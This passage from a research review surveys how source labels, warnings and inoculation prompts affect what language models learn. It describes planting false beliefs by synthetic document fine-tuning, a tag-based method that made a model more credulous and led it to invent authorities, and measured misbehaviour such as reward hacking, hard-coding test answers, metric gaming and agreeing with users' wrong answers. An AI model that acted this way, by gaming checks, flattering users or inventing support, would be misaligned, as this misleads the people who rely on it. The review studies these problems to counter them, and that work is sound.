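A user can also put an address at the start of a prompt. With labelled pretraining, this changes how well the model answers. Gao and colleagues compared two real sites, 4chan and the trivia site Fact Monster, on questions with no worked examples:

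| Test | No address | boards.4chan.org | www.factmonster.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

The model has learned that correct answers are a little more likely on one site than on the other. However, Fact Monster's pages also look more like a quiz, and that alone could explain much of the difference. The researchers also invented a suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com. This raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model's rose by 0.1. On TruthfulQA, labelled pretraining gave no such advantage. The invented address, www.factcheckfun.com, added 1.6 points for the MeCo model and 1.9 for the standard one.

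Adding Wikipedia's address also made the MeCo model's writing much less toxic, and it helped the standard model to a lesser extent. A model evidently learns something about what to expect from Wikipedia even from unlabelled pretraining, because web pages often mention each other's names and addresses.

In all these tests, the address influences what the model writes, as if the answer were going to appear on that site. That is different from trusting a claim from the site, and the study didn't test whether giving the model such a claim changes its answer.

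The success of invented addresses also suggests a risk. If a model came to trust text below Wikipedia's address, anyone could type that address above a false claim. Castillo and colleagues built a model with 3 billion parameters that removes this weakness for a different kind of label. The labels go through a separate part of the network, which the main part can read from but not write to, so text in the prompt cannot alter them. In tests, the labels still controlled the model's writing when prompts were optimised to counteract them. But these labels describe the content of the coming passage, using 844 features taken from another model. The tests also measured only how well the labels steered the model's writing, not whether the model treated the text it read as true.

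### Long prompts and short prompts

Labels can make a model worse at working out the source for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) shows this with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings by repeatedly replacing one symbol with several others. The grammars had five levels of rules with two options at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. A label revealed the choice at none, one, three or all five of the levels. Half the training strings had labels and the other half had blanks instead.

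The researchers then gave the models the start of a string, without a label, and checked whether they completed it grammatically:

| Levels revealed by the label in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The most detailed labels severely reduced performance on short prompts and brought no clear benefit on long ones. Partial labels improved performance by a few points once the prompt was long enough.

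To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the prediction into the same two parts as Castillo and colleagues. Labels make it easier to learn what follows under each grammar, but they give the model less practice in inferring the grammar from the string. Only a long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this. Probes of the models' activations support this explanation. With five tokens of text, the probes could identify the grammar in the unlabelled model, but they did no better than chance for the models with three or five levels revealed. The gap largely closed at 50 to 100 tokens.

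However, the models all predicted the next token about equally well at every position tested, including the fifth. If some models could not identify the grammar, their predictions there should have been worse. Higuchi and colleagues attribute the equal averages to a trade-off between the two parts, but that does not explain why the losses match at the fifth position, where the probes differ most.

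A similar pattern appears with real text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with labels on 90% of the documents. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with full URLs averaged 47.8 on nine tests, against 46.7 for the model trained without labels, which it matched after only 60 billion tokens. With no examples, its lead shrank to 0.2 points. Worked examples lengthen the prompt but also demonstrate the task, so this comparison isolates the effect of prompt length less well than the one with grammars.

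Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their MeCo model matched the model trained without labels when both were given five examples, and scored slightly lower when neither was given any. They suggest that differences in data, models or test software may be responsible. The evidence that URLs help is therefore stronger than the evidence for MeCo's recipe of 90% of training with labels followed by 10% without.

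The weakness on short prompts could affect source discernment, though no one has tested this. A search result or a sentence a user pastes in may be only a line or two long and have no web address. If labels make it harder for a model to recognise the kind of source from a short passage, they could make it worse at judging such snippets.

### Kinds of label and where to put them

Labelling documents with quality scores or topics did not help in Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiments, but those labels were coarse. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), tested finer labels and also moved the labels to the end of the document. The coarse quality scores were 3, 4 or 5, and the fine ones ranged from 25 to 50. The model trained without labels scored 46.7.

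| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full URL | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | Not tested |

A label placed after a document can't help the model predict the text before it, and the same is true of the tags at the end of definitions in the alias experiments. The label does count in the loss, so the model must infer it, such as the document's topic, from the text. This trains the model to recognise kinds of documents.

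The blank tokens contain no information about the document, yet they recovered part of the gain. The model's attention to them varied with the quality of the text, so it seems to have used them to store its own estimate of that quality. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to labels may come simply from having extra tokens to use this way, although an empty label consisting of only its two boundary markers did not help.

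A full URL also contains clues unrelated to the source's identity. The part after the domain often summarises the page, and the model can copy words from it. The domain alone scored 47.2 and the rest of the address 46.9, so neither accounts for the whole gain. Adding a fine-grained quality score to the URL sped up learning at first but made no difference by the end of training.

The quality scores come from a classifier that rates how educational a page is, so, like the Olmo team's scores, they do not measure reliability. The researchers also used a collection that already excluded pages scoring below 3, which left little poor text for the model to learn to recognise.

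The probes in *Beyond URLs* give the best evidence that labels can improve a model's own recognition of sources. They are classifiers trained to identify a document's quality, its topic or which of 13 *Guardian* journalists wrote it, using a model's activations after up to 100 tokens of the document with no label. The model trained without labels did worst on all three tasks, and models trained with URLs were among the best at identifying quality and authorship. This need not conflict with the grammar study, where the disadvantage of labels had largely disappeared by about 100 tokens. But a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and *Beyond URLs* does not test whether the model believes a well-written document more than a poor one.

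### Labels that settle which local answer applies

The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. A model trained on news from both countries sees both start dates, and a source label could help it learn which date belongs to which country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this by pretraining models on news articles, with or without the URL, country and continent above each one. They wrote 1,700 questions that do not name a country and paired each with two countries that have different answers. A model "switches" if changing the country in the prompt shifts its preference towards the new country's answer.

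| Parameters | Pretrained without labels | Pretrained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both columns show results with the country and continent in the prompt. Without them the two prompts would be identical, so no model could switch. Labelled pretraining adds 1.7 points at the smaller size and 2.8 at the larger, much less than increasing the model size does. Even the best model switched on fewer than a quarter of the pairs. The researchers trained each model once.

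The researchers also measured how well the models predicted news text from each region. The URL alone gave nearly the full benefit of all three labels, probably because a URL often reveals the country as well as the outlet. When the researchers left one continent out of the training data, labels did not make up for the missing articles.

This result is relevant to false claims because it shows that a label can help a model hold two conflicting answers and choose between them by origin. A model might similarly learn that a vaccine is safe according to one site and deadly according to another. But in *MAPLE* both answers are correct where they apply, so the model doesn't need to learn to discount either. The study measures how well a model matches answers to places. It doesn't measure how readily a model accepts false claims or how well it distinguishes reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

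### Good and bad tokens

A label can also rate the text instead of naming its source. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this approach, called conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored each sentence or line of the training data automatically and put a token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. When the model is in use, the prompt starts with the "good" token. The model still learns from the bad text, but the tokens signal when not to write like it.

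The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, the scorer was a classifier for offensive comments. The model's writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The researchers had similar success in reducing personal information, such as names and email addresses, and Python code that broke a style guide.

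They also tried removing the bad documents. Filtering came first or second at reducing bad output in every experiment, but in the experiments on personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method. Conditional training kept most of that ability, which is one argument for labelling doubtful text instead of deleting it.

Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the tokens late, in ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their pretraining. Using the tokens from the start worked better in all three experiments. On personal information, where lower is better, the scores were 0.0013 with tokens throughout, 0.0018 with tokens for the second half only and 0.0023 with tokens for the last tenth. The models that started late also saw fewer labelled sentences, so the difference could be due to quantity as much as order.

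Korbak and colleagues give falsehoods as the first example of text that a model should not imitate, but did not test falsehoods. A classifier can recognise an insult from its wording, but it needs the correct date to recognise a false one. Labelling documents with their web addresses is more practical in this respect because it requires no such judgement. The experiments also measured only what the models wrote, not whether a model would be less likely to believe a claim after seeing it marked with the "bad" token in training. Later work on tokens that isolate unwanted content comes closer to testing this.

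### Citing a document from pretraining

If a language model could name the documents behind its answers, readers could check those answers. To train a model to do this, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, continued training an existing model on 100,000 documents, each with a unique identifier. Every document mixed facts about two to four invented people, and its identifier combined the first three letters of their surnames. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and cite the identifier. For the question "Where does Lora Johnston work?", the correct response was "Microsoft Teams" with the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

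The fine-tuning covered only some of the documents, and the test used questions about the rest, so the model had to connect each fact with an identifier it had seen only in the first stage. It could do this reasonably well, with little decline in its ability to predict text. When the identifier appeared only at the end of each document, the model learned to produce it after reading the whole document but not after a single fact. It did better when it first recited the rest of the document, or when the identifier came after every sentence. Showing each document several times with its sentences in a different order also helped. Unlike MeCo's addresses, these identifiers have to count in the loss, since the model must learn to write them.

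*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by adding training tasks that link a document's content to its identifier in both directions. These tasks raised citation precision and recall by up to 32 points over methods that only place identifiers in the text.

A model can name a source correctly without assessing its reliability. In the corpus that Khalifa and colleagues built, each fact appears in exactly one document and no document contradicts another, so a model could get a perfect score while treating every document as true. Citation might still help a model discount unreliable sources if the model first named its source and then assessed whether to rely on it. In a similar experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate a news outlet before using its figure, which made the models respond somewhat more to reliability. Nobody has combined this rating step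 with citation.

### From knowing a source to discounting it

The formula for guessing a source also helps explain why a model can know its sources well and still not discount the bad ones. When a user asks a question without a label, the model's answer should follow

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, source) × P(source | question)

Suppose a newspaper dates the opening of a bridge to 1931 and a forum dates it to 1913. A model trained with source labels, having learned this well, gives 1931 a probability of 95% after the newspaper's address and 5% after the forum's. If the model treats a question as equally likely to come from either site, it gives 1931 a probability of 50%. If it instead gives the newspaper a weight of 90%, the probability of 1931 rises to 86%. The model has learned the same things about the two sites in both cases, so only the weights determine how far it discounts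 the forum.

Labels mainly sharpen the first factor. Pretraining sets the weights according to which site's text the question resembles, and a cooldown without labels gives the model practice at guessing this. The process need not give an accurate site more weight than an inaccurate one. A forum of short questions and answers might even get more weight than a newspaper, because its text looks more like what users type. Post-training could shift the weights towards careful writers, as the persona account predicts, but Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with post-training.

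The formula describes answers that a model draws from its weights. It doesn't cover the possibility, raised by the random-tag experiments, that a label makes the model learn less from a document. To test this, a developer could give each site a random string as its address and make some sites unreliable by having them contradict the rest of the training data on many points. Each site would also make some claims that nothing else in the data confirms or contradicts. If labels taught the model only what each site says, it would later repeat these unconfirmed claims as readily from unreliable sites as from reliable ones. If labels also made it learn less from unreliable sites, it would repeat fewer of those sites' unconfirmed claims than a model trained on the same text without addresses, and no fewer of the reliable sites'.

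## Labels that tell a model not to believe a document

If a label can change how far a model internalises a document, the effect should be easiest to find when the label is a warning that the document is false. Such a warning is explicit, whereas a web address only hints at reliability, and a model has to learn how to interpret that hint. Experiments with warnings test whether labels affect later learning by measuring what a model believes after training, not how it weighs sources in a prompt.

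### Planting a false belief

To test whether a warning stops a model from believing a false claim, researchers first need a reliable way to make the model believe the claim without the warning. They can do this with synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers start with a detailed description of a world where a false claim is true, such as one where cakes are baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model expands the description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

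After this training, a model might recite the claim without relying on it. The study therefore measures "belief depth", meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. The first part is generality. A model that believes the cake claim should use it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is robustness. The model should keep to the claim when a prompt warns that recent training included a falsehood, or when a second model argues against it for four turns. The third is internal representation. The researchers train probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations, then apply them to the implanted claim.

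The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Fine-tuning produced deep belief in most of them. The models applied the claims in indirect tasks and defended them in debate, citing details from the invented documents. More reasoning did not weaken these beliefs, as Qwen3 32B rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through.

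Stating a claim in a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, had a shallower effect. The model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. Even after fine-tuning, models believed egregious claims inconsistently. A model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law.

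Standard probes classified most implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, still detected most of the falsehoods. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before then.

The best predictor of success was how plausible the claim was to the model before fine-tuning. The probability the model initially gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. Varied documents made models better at applying a claim but hardly affected their answers to direct questions about it.

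The tests with changed names and plainer wording showed that the documents' apparent credibility mattered little. Llama rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written but still learned from them.

### Warnings on false documents

The researchers then added warnings. The shortest was one sentence saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. They tried similar warnings on invented conversations between a user and an assistant, and also told the model to pretend the story was true. They removed all of these labels at test time.

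| Label during training | Belief without the label |
|---|---|
| Documents with a short warning | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Documents with a long, specific warning | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Conversations with a warning | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | None for egregious claims, and lower for others on one test |
| Conversations with an instruction to pretend | None for any kind of claim |

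The warnings failed even though the model could understand them. When the researchers showed Llama a labelled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily recognised the document as false. Models can also recognise a bad source in a prompt and still not discount it. Llama absorbed false claims just as readily after training on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explains the technique, synthetic document fine-tuning.

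Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents tend to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, the researchers in the same study put a short, meaningless tag at the start of every synthetic document, excluded the tag from the loss and mixed in ordinary web pages without it. The models then mentioned the claim much less often but still believed it, so a label can teach a model when to raise a subject without making it doubt what it has read.

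The instruction to pretend kept the model from believing the false story, which the warnings failed to do. The researchers suspect that the instruction leads the model to store the story as part of a role, so its ordinary answers do not change. But the instruction worked fully only in conversations. The prompt also contained the whole false story, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pretending from the effect of having already read the story.

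### Editing the gradients instead

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) uses a small learned module, called Goggles, to alter the gradients during fine-tuning, and leaves the documents unchanged, with no warning added. The module supplies what Penman calls an "epistemic frame", the stance a model takes towards what it reads, such as treating it as fact or as fiction.

Penman tested this on Qwen3-8B with two sets of about 10,000 documents. One set says that the pop star Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other describes an invented dentist in Portland. There were also small sets of documents about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows how often the model then treated the content as false:

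| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with no warning | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Warnings before and after each document | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, fictional frame | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, provenance frame | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

Penman's summary figures are about 9% with warnings and 91% with Goggles. The 91% appears to average over both frames, since the fictional frame alone averages 88%. Training without any warning averages 15%, so the 9% is not evidence that the warnings helped.

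Two nested training loops produce the Goggles module. The inner loop is ordinary fine-tuning on documents that present a false claim as true. It trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. At each step, Goggles uses the adapter's inputs, outputs and gradients to compute a correction, which it adds to the gradients.

The outer loop trains Goggles itself. It tests the adapted model, the "student", on questions about the claim without showing it any document. A "teacher", which is the original model with a prompt saying that the document is fictional, has already answered the same questions. The outer loop adjusts Goggles so that future inner training will bring the student closer to the teacher. It minimises

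loss = Σ [KL(claim questions) + λ · KL(unrelated questions)]

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the target. The sum runs over several points in the inner training. On unrelated questions the target is the original model's ordinary behaviour, so Goggles isn't rewarded for teaching the student to call everything fictional. Penman set λ to 1, which weights the two parts equally. Tracing the effect of every correction through hundreds of inner steps would take too much memory, so the outer loop replays only short stretches of those steps.

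In the provenance frame, the teacher's prompt calls each document false and says that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research planted it to test whether models absorb false claims. The trained model mentioned this origin in 79% of the answers that rejected claims about the dentist, in 10% of those that rejected claims about Sheeran, and never in answers to neutral questions. A model can evidently store a claim along with its source and the fact that it is false, then recall the source mainly when asked whether the claim is true.

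In-context distillation is the main rival method. Like Goggles, it trains the student to imitate a teacher that has read the frame, but it does so while the student is learning the documents. It did slightly better than the fictional Goggles on Sheeran and much better on the dentist, but it requires new questions and new teacher answers for every subject. Penman estimates that the 74 smaller document sets would have needed about 1,000 questions. Goggles instead needs a lot of compute up front, about 190 GPU-hours (12 hours on 16 H100 processors). That training produced a module for one frame, one base model and one adapter configuration. The module then works on new documents without a teacher.

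The model's general ability did not measurably decline, and its knowledge of real facts related to the invented subjects hardly changed. These checks cover what the model already knew, so they do not show whether it would also doubt new, true documents about unfamiliar people. The method has worked only on adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model also does not adopt the frame if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is lower than the one used to train Goggles.

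A developer decides which documents pass through Goggles, and the model learns to treat their content as false, so it does not learn to judge sources itself. But the result shows that a model's weights can hold a claim together with the knowledge that it is false, so warnings must fail because of how fine-tuning uses them.

### Why warnings fail when source tags have some effect

In the random-tag experiments, a model learned less from definitions with an unreliable tag. Surprisingly, a plain warning seems to reduce learning less than a random string does. Repetition may be one reason. The random tags had a small effect, and the model still partly absorbed definitions with the unreliable tag. Thousands of documents about one claim could outweigh an effect of that size.

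Suppose a warning removed three quarters of each document's effect. The 40,000 documents would then have the effect of 10,000, which is enough to produce high belief in the more plausible claims. Warnings would noticeably lower belief only in the egregious claims, where belief keeps rising with extra documents, and this matches the results. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 documents would test this explanation. Warnings also failed in Penman's runs with smaller document sets, which is some evidence against it, but those runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the long runs.

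The random tags also helped the model predict question-answer pairs elsewhere in its training data, whereas nothing else in the warning experiments' training data depended on whether the labelled claims were true. The model could therefore predict that data equally well without using the warnings. To test whether this difference matters, researchers could repeat the random-tag design with English warnings. The training data would include labelled documents about every subject, but question-answer pairs contradicting them for only some subjects. If the model then treated the claims about the remaining subjects as doubtful, it would have learned to use the warnings because they helped it predict the question-answer pairs.

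Penman suggests that the label may be too short compared with the document. A typical synthetic document has about 500 tokens, nearly all of which teach the claim. But length alone seems an unlikely explanation, because longer and more conspicuous warnings worked no better in *Believe It or Not*, and a single token before useful text was enough to recover much of the lost capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. A better test would put a short marker before every sentence, close to each false statement.

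The wording of these labels may also be unfamiliar to the model. Few web pages begin with a statement that everything below is false, whereas novels, satire and expert rebuttals are common. An informal experiment posted on an online forum compared such framings for one false claim. A flat denial had little effect, while attributing the document to a known fiction author or adding an expert's denial reduced belief significantly. A reader objected that the model might just have learned to disbelieve that particular claim, and the experimenter agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained most of the result, so the evidence is weak. A stronger test would use many claims, keep the labels the same length and avoid labels that repeat or correct the claim.

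### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting does almost the opposite of adding a warning. During training, the developer prompts the model for the behaviour it should not keep, then removes the prompt when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate this with school mathematics problems whose answers were rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without that prompt, but still often used capitals.

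Inoculation also worked on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful in many other ways. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training nearly eliminated the broader harm for three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment caused by reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) when a developer used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of a production model.

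Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so that training has less reason to change the model as a whole. The loss on a single token shows how this could work. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of p, the loss is −log p, and

upward push on that token's score = 1 − p

The score is the number that the model converts into a probability, and the push on a word's score is one minus that word's probability. Consider a hypothetical document that says Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal. Without a label, the model might give "Sheeran" a probability of 0.001, so the push is 0.999. A warning that the document is false does little to help the model predict what it says, so it might raise the probability only to 0.002 and leave the push almost unchanged. A prompt that asks for an article about Sheeran's victory makes the name much easier to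 predict, and might raise the probability to 0.9 and cut the push to 0.1.

Several results support this account. A prompt worked against emergent misalignment only if it described the unwanted behaviour, broadly or in detail. A placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of the fault did not work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found that the prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training worked best for inoculation. This is expected under this account, because such prompts make the training examples easier to predict.

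A prompt can also get its meaning from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to use capitals when the system prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" inoculated against capitals less well than a direct request for capitals. This suggests that a source label with no inherent meaning could limit what a model learns from later text if earlier training had taught the model what to expect after the label.

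Predictability does not fully explain the results in *Believe It or Not*. The long warning summarised the false story, which should have made the documents much easier to predict, but the model still came to believe the plausible claims. Perhaps a summary leaves too many details to learn, or perhaps preventing belief also requires an instruction to behave as if the story were true.

Inoculation research mostly concerns behaviour, not factual belief. A short prompt can describe a habit such as speaking Spanish almost completely, but it cannot contain every name and date in a thousand false documents. Success with habits is therefore only indirect evidence that labels can stop a model from believing falsehoods.

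### Tokens with a learned meaning

Some researchers have replaced the English prompt with a new token. A developer can then decide what the token means and prevent the model from producing it. But a new token means nothing to the model at first, and prompts without a relevant meaning do not inoculate.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, therefore teach the label's meaning during midtraining. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" context, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. In these documents, AI systems may behave harmfully inside the context, so that researchers can study them, but behave well outside it. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with the quarantine token in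 the system prompt.

Without the token, the resulting model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had skipped the special midtraining. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The same words in the system prompt had no effect on a model without the midtraining, so the effect came from what the model had learned from the documents. Some versions that learned only about other kinds of harm, such as deception, still partly confined the bad advice to the quarantine context.

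This is a rare case in which a model learns from documents what a label means, and that meaning then limits what it learns from later material with the label. The order matters because the token used as the label has to acquire its meaning before the harmful advice appears. But the effect did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting was simpler and reduced harmful advice more. Prompts resembling those used in training also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token.

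In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a special token before individual sentences about biology that a classifier scored as hazardous. They did this during continued pretraining and excluded the token from the loss. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions after the token and refuse the same questions without it. In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79% to 18%, while the average on general knowledge and ordinary biology fell only from 80% to 74%.

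The hazardous facts in that experiment are true, and the method works better if the model knows them. When Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively. The fine-tuning also trained refusal directly, whereas a source label on a web page comes with no such training. The experiment tested what a model is willing to say, so it provides little evidence about whether a label would make a model doubt what it reads.

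### Leakage

Inoculation often leaves some of the unwanted behaviour in the model. The behaviour can appear under unrelated prompts, and a user can often bring it back by typing the inoculation prompt or something similar. Tan and colleagues could still elicit misaligned answers with a prompt that mentioned the security of the model's code. One explanation is that the model has learned only that one prompt goes with bad behaviour, and its training included too few other prompts for it to learn where the behaviour should stop.

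*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation. The method is meant for training data in which nearly all examples combine a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, and only a small clean set shows the wanted one alone. The researchers pair the clean examples with various other prompts, so that the training data explicitly shows the unwanted behaviour stopping when the inoculation prompt is absent. This substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour compared with ordinary inoculation, and preserved more of the wanted one.

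In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) address the problem of users typing the prompt. They train the embedding of a new token, the list of numbers that represents it, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They use this token as the inoculation label and delete it before release, so users cannot enter it. After stratified inoculation with an English prompt, typing that prompt produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time on the main tasks where the comparison was informative. With the deleted token, the rate was at most 8%. However, the behaviour remains in the weights, and attackers with access to them could partly recover it in two of the three models.

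The table shows how often, or how strongly, Qwen3.6-27B displayed four unwanted traits when the prompt did not ask for them. The first and last rows are scores out of 100.

| Trait | No inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric | 78 | 17 | 15 |
| Hard-coding answers to programming tests | 96% | 5% | 4% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 30% | 18% | 27% |
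| Harassment | 25 | 18 | 20 |

Of these traits, agreeing with a user's wrong answer is the closest to credulity, and inoculation reduced it far less than it reduced the two kinds of cheating. In OLMo, the other model tested for this trait, stratified inoculation made no difference and the learned token made agreement slightly more common. Inoculation's success with cheating is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the trait most relevant to trust.

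### False facts that depend on a tag

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tied factual beliefs to a label, although their purpose was to make a model more credulous. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt, so that safety researchers could test how it behaves under different beliefs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting a tag that stated the fact before each document and excluding the tag from the loss.

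They then placed new false facts in the tag and asked questions that depended on them. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt. The rate of such answers rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On harder tests, belief was weaker than when the model was fine-tuned on the fact itself, especially when a user argued against it.

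Sutradhar and Roger checked the model's internal state by translating its activations into the words they made more likely and counting words such as "false" and "incorrect". A false fact in the tag produced many such words in the original model, but in the trained model it produced about as few as a true fact did. This suggests that the trained model was doing more than answering as if the false fact were true, although a search for particular words could miss other signs of doubt.

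The learning rate determined whether belief stayed tied to the tag. With the tag present, the model came to believe the facts equally well at all three rates tested. Without the tag, its belief stayed at the level of the untrained model at the lowest rate but rose at both higher rates. Training on documents that assert a falsehood therefore need not make a model believe it everywhere, provided the label states the content and the learning rate is low enough.

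The contrast with the meaningless tag in *Believe It or Not* fits the explanation for inoculation. Both studies put a tag before synthetic documents and excluded it from the loss. The belief persisted without the tag when every document had the same one, but could depend on the tag when it stated the fact. The studies also differ in learning rate, number of documents per fact and other training data, so the content of the tag may not fully explain the different results.

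The method weakens source discernment. When the original model accepted a tagged fact, it almost always cited the source, so a reader could judge it. The trained model often presented the fact as its own knowledge, and sometimes invented authorities to support it. A label that keeps falsehoods out of a model's general beliefs could therefore make the model more credulous about anything that carries the label in a prompt.

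A web address is less informative than a tag that states the fact, but it may become more informative than a meaningless tag. At first, a model can predict almost nothing about a page's specific claims from its address. But if a site's errors follow a rule, like the lobby group's understated emissions figures, the model could learn to predict them from the address, and would then have less reason to change its general beliefs about emissions. The address would be little help in predicting one-off inventions. If inoculation works for facts as it does for habits, source labels should protect a model better against a site's coherent errors than against its isolated ones.

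## What curricula change in pretraining

Developers can control the order in which a model trains on documents, as well as how the documents are labelled. Evidence about sources could affect how the model learns from more of the later documents if it appears early, while putting reliable sources last might let their claims displace conflicting ones. But studies of data order almost always test whether a better order produces a more capable model for the same amount of computing. They don't directly test any of the links between training data and trust, though they do show how large the effects of order are and what else changes when the order does.

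### A score and a schedule

A curriculum consists of a score for each document and a schedule that sets the order of training based on those scores. The simplest schedule sorts all the documents from lowest to highest score. A paced schedule groups documents by score and goes through the groups in order, drawing documents at random within each. An interleaved schedule goes through the full range of scores several times.

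A difficulty score might be the length of a document or the variety of its vocabulary. A quality score usually comes from a classifier that compares a page with examples the developer likes. An ordering by source uses the document's origin, so children's books might come before Wikipedia. None of these measures reliability, since a false claim can be easy to read. The quality scores in the next experiment come from the same kind of classifier that the Olmo team used.

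### Saving the best text for last

Many developers keep their best text for the end of pretraining, because a model partly forgets what it learned early. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash among the models trained this way. Developers also tend to lower the learning rate as training goes on, which makes each update smaller. Smaller updates limit the effect of random differences between batches, but they also mean that the best documents arrive when each document can change the model least.

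Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, the sorted data gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text. Most of that advantage disappeared when the rate fell, and the further it fell, the less remained. Average scores on eight benchmarks were:

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last |
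|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout training | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with the last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

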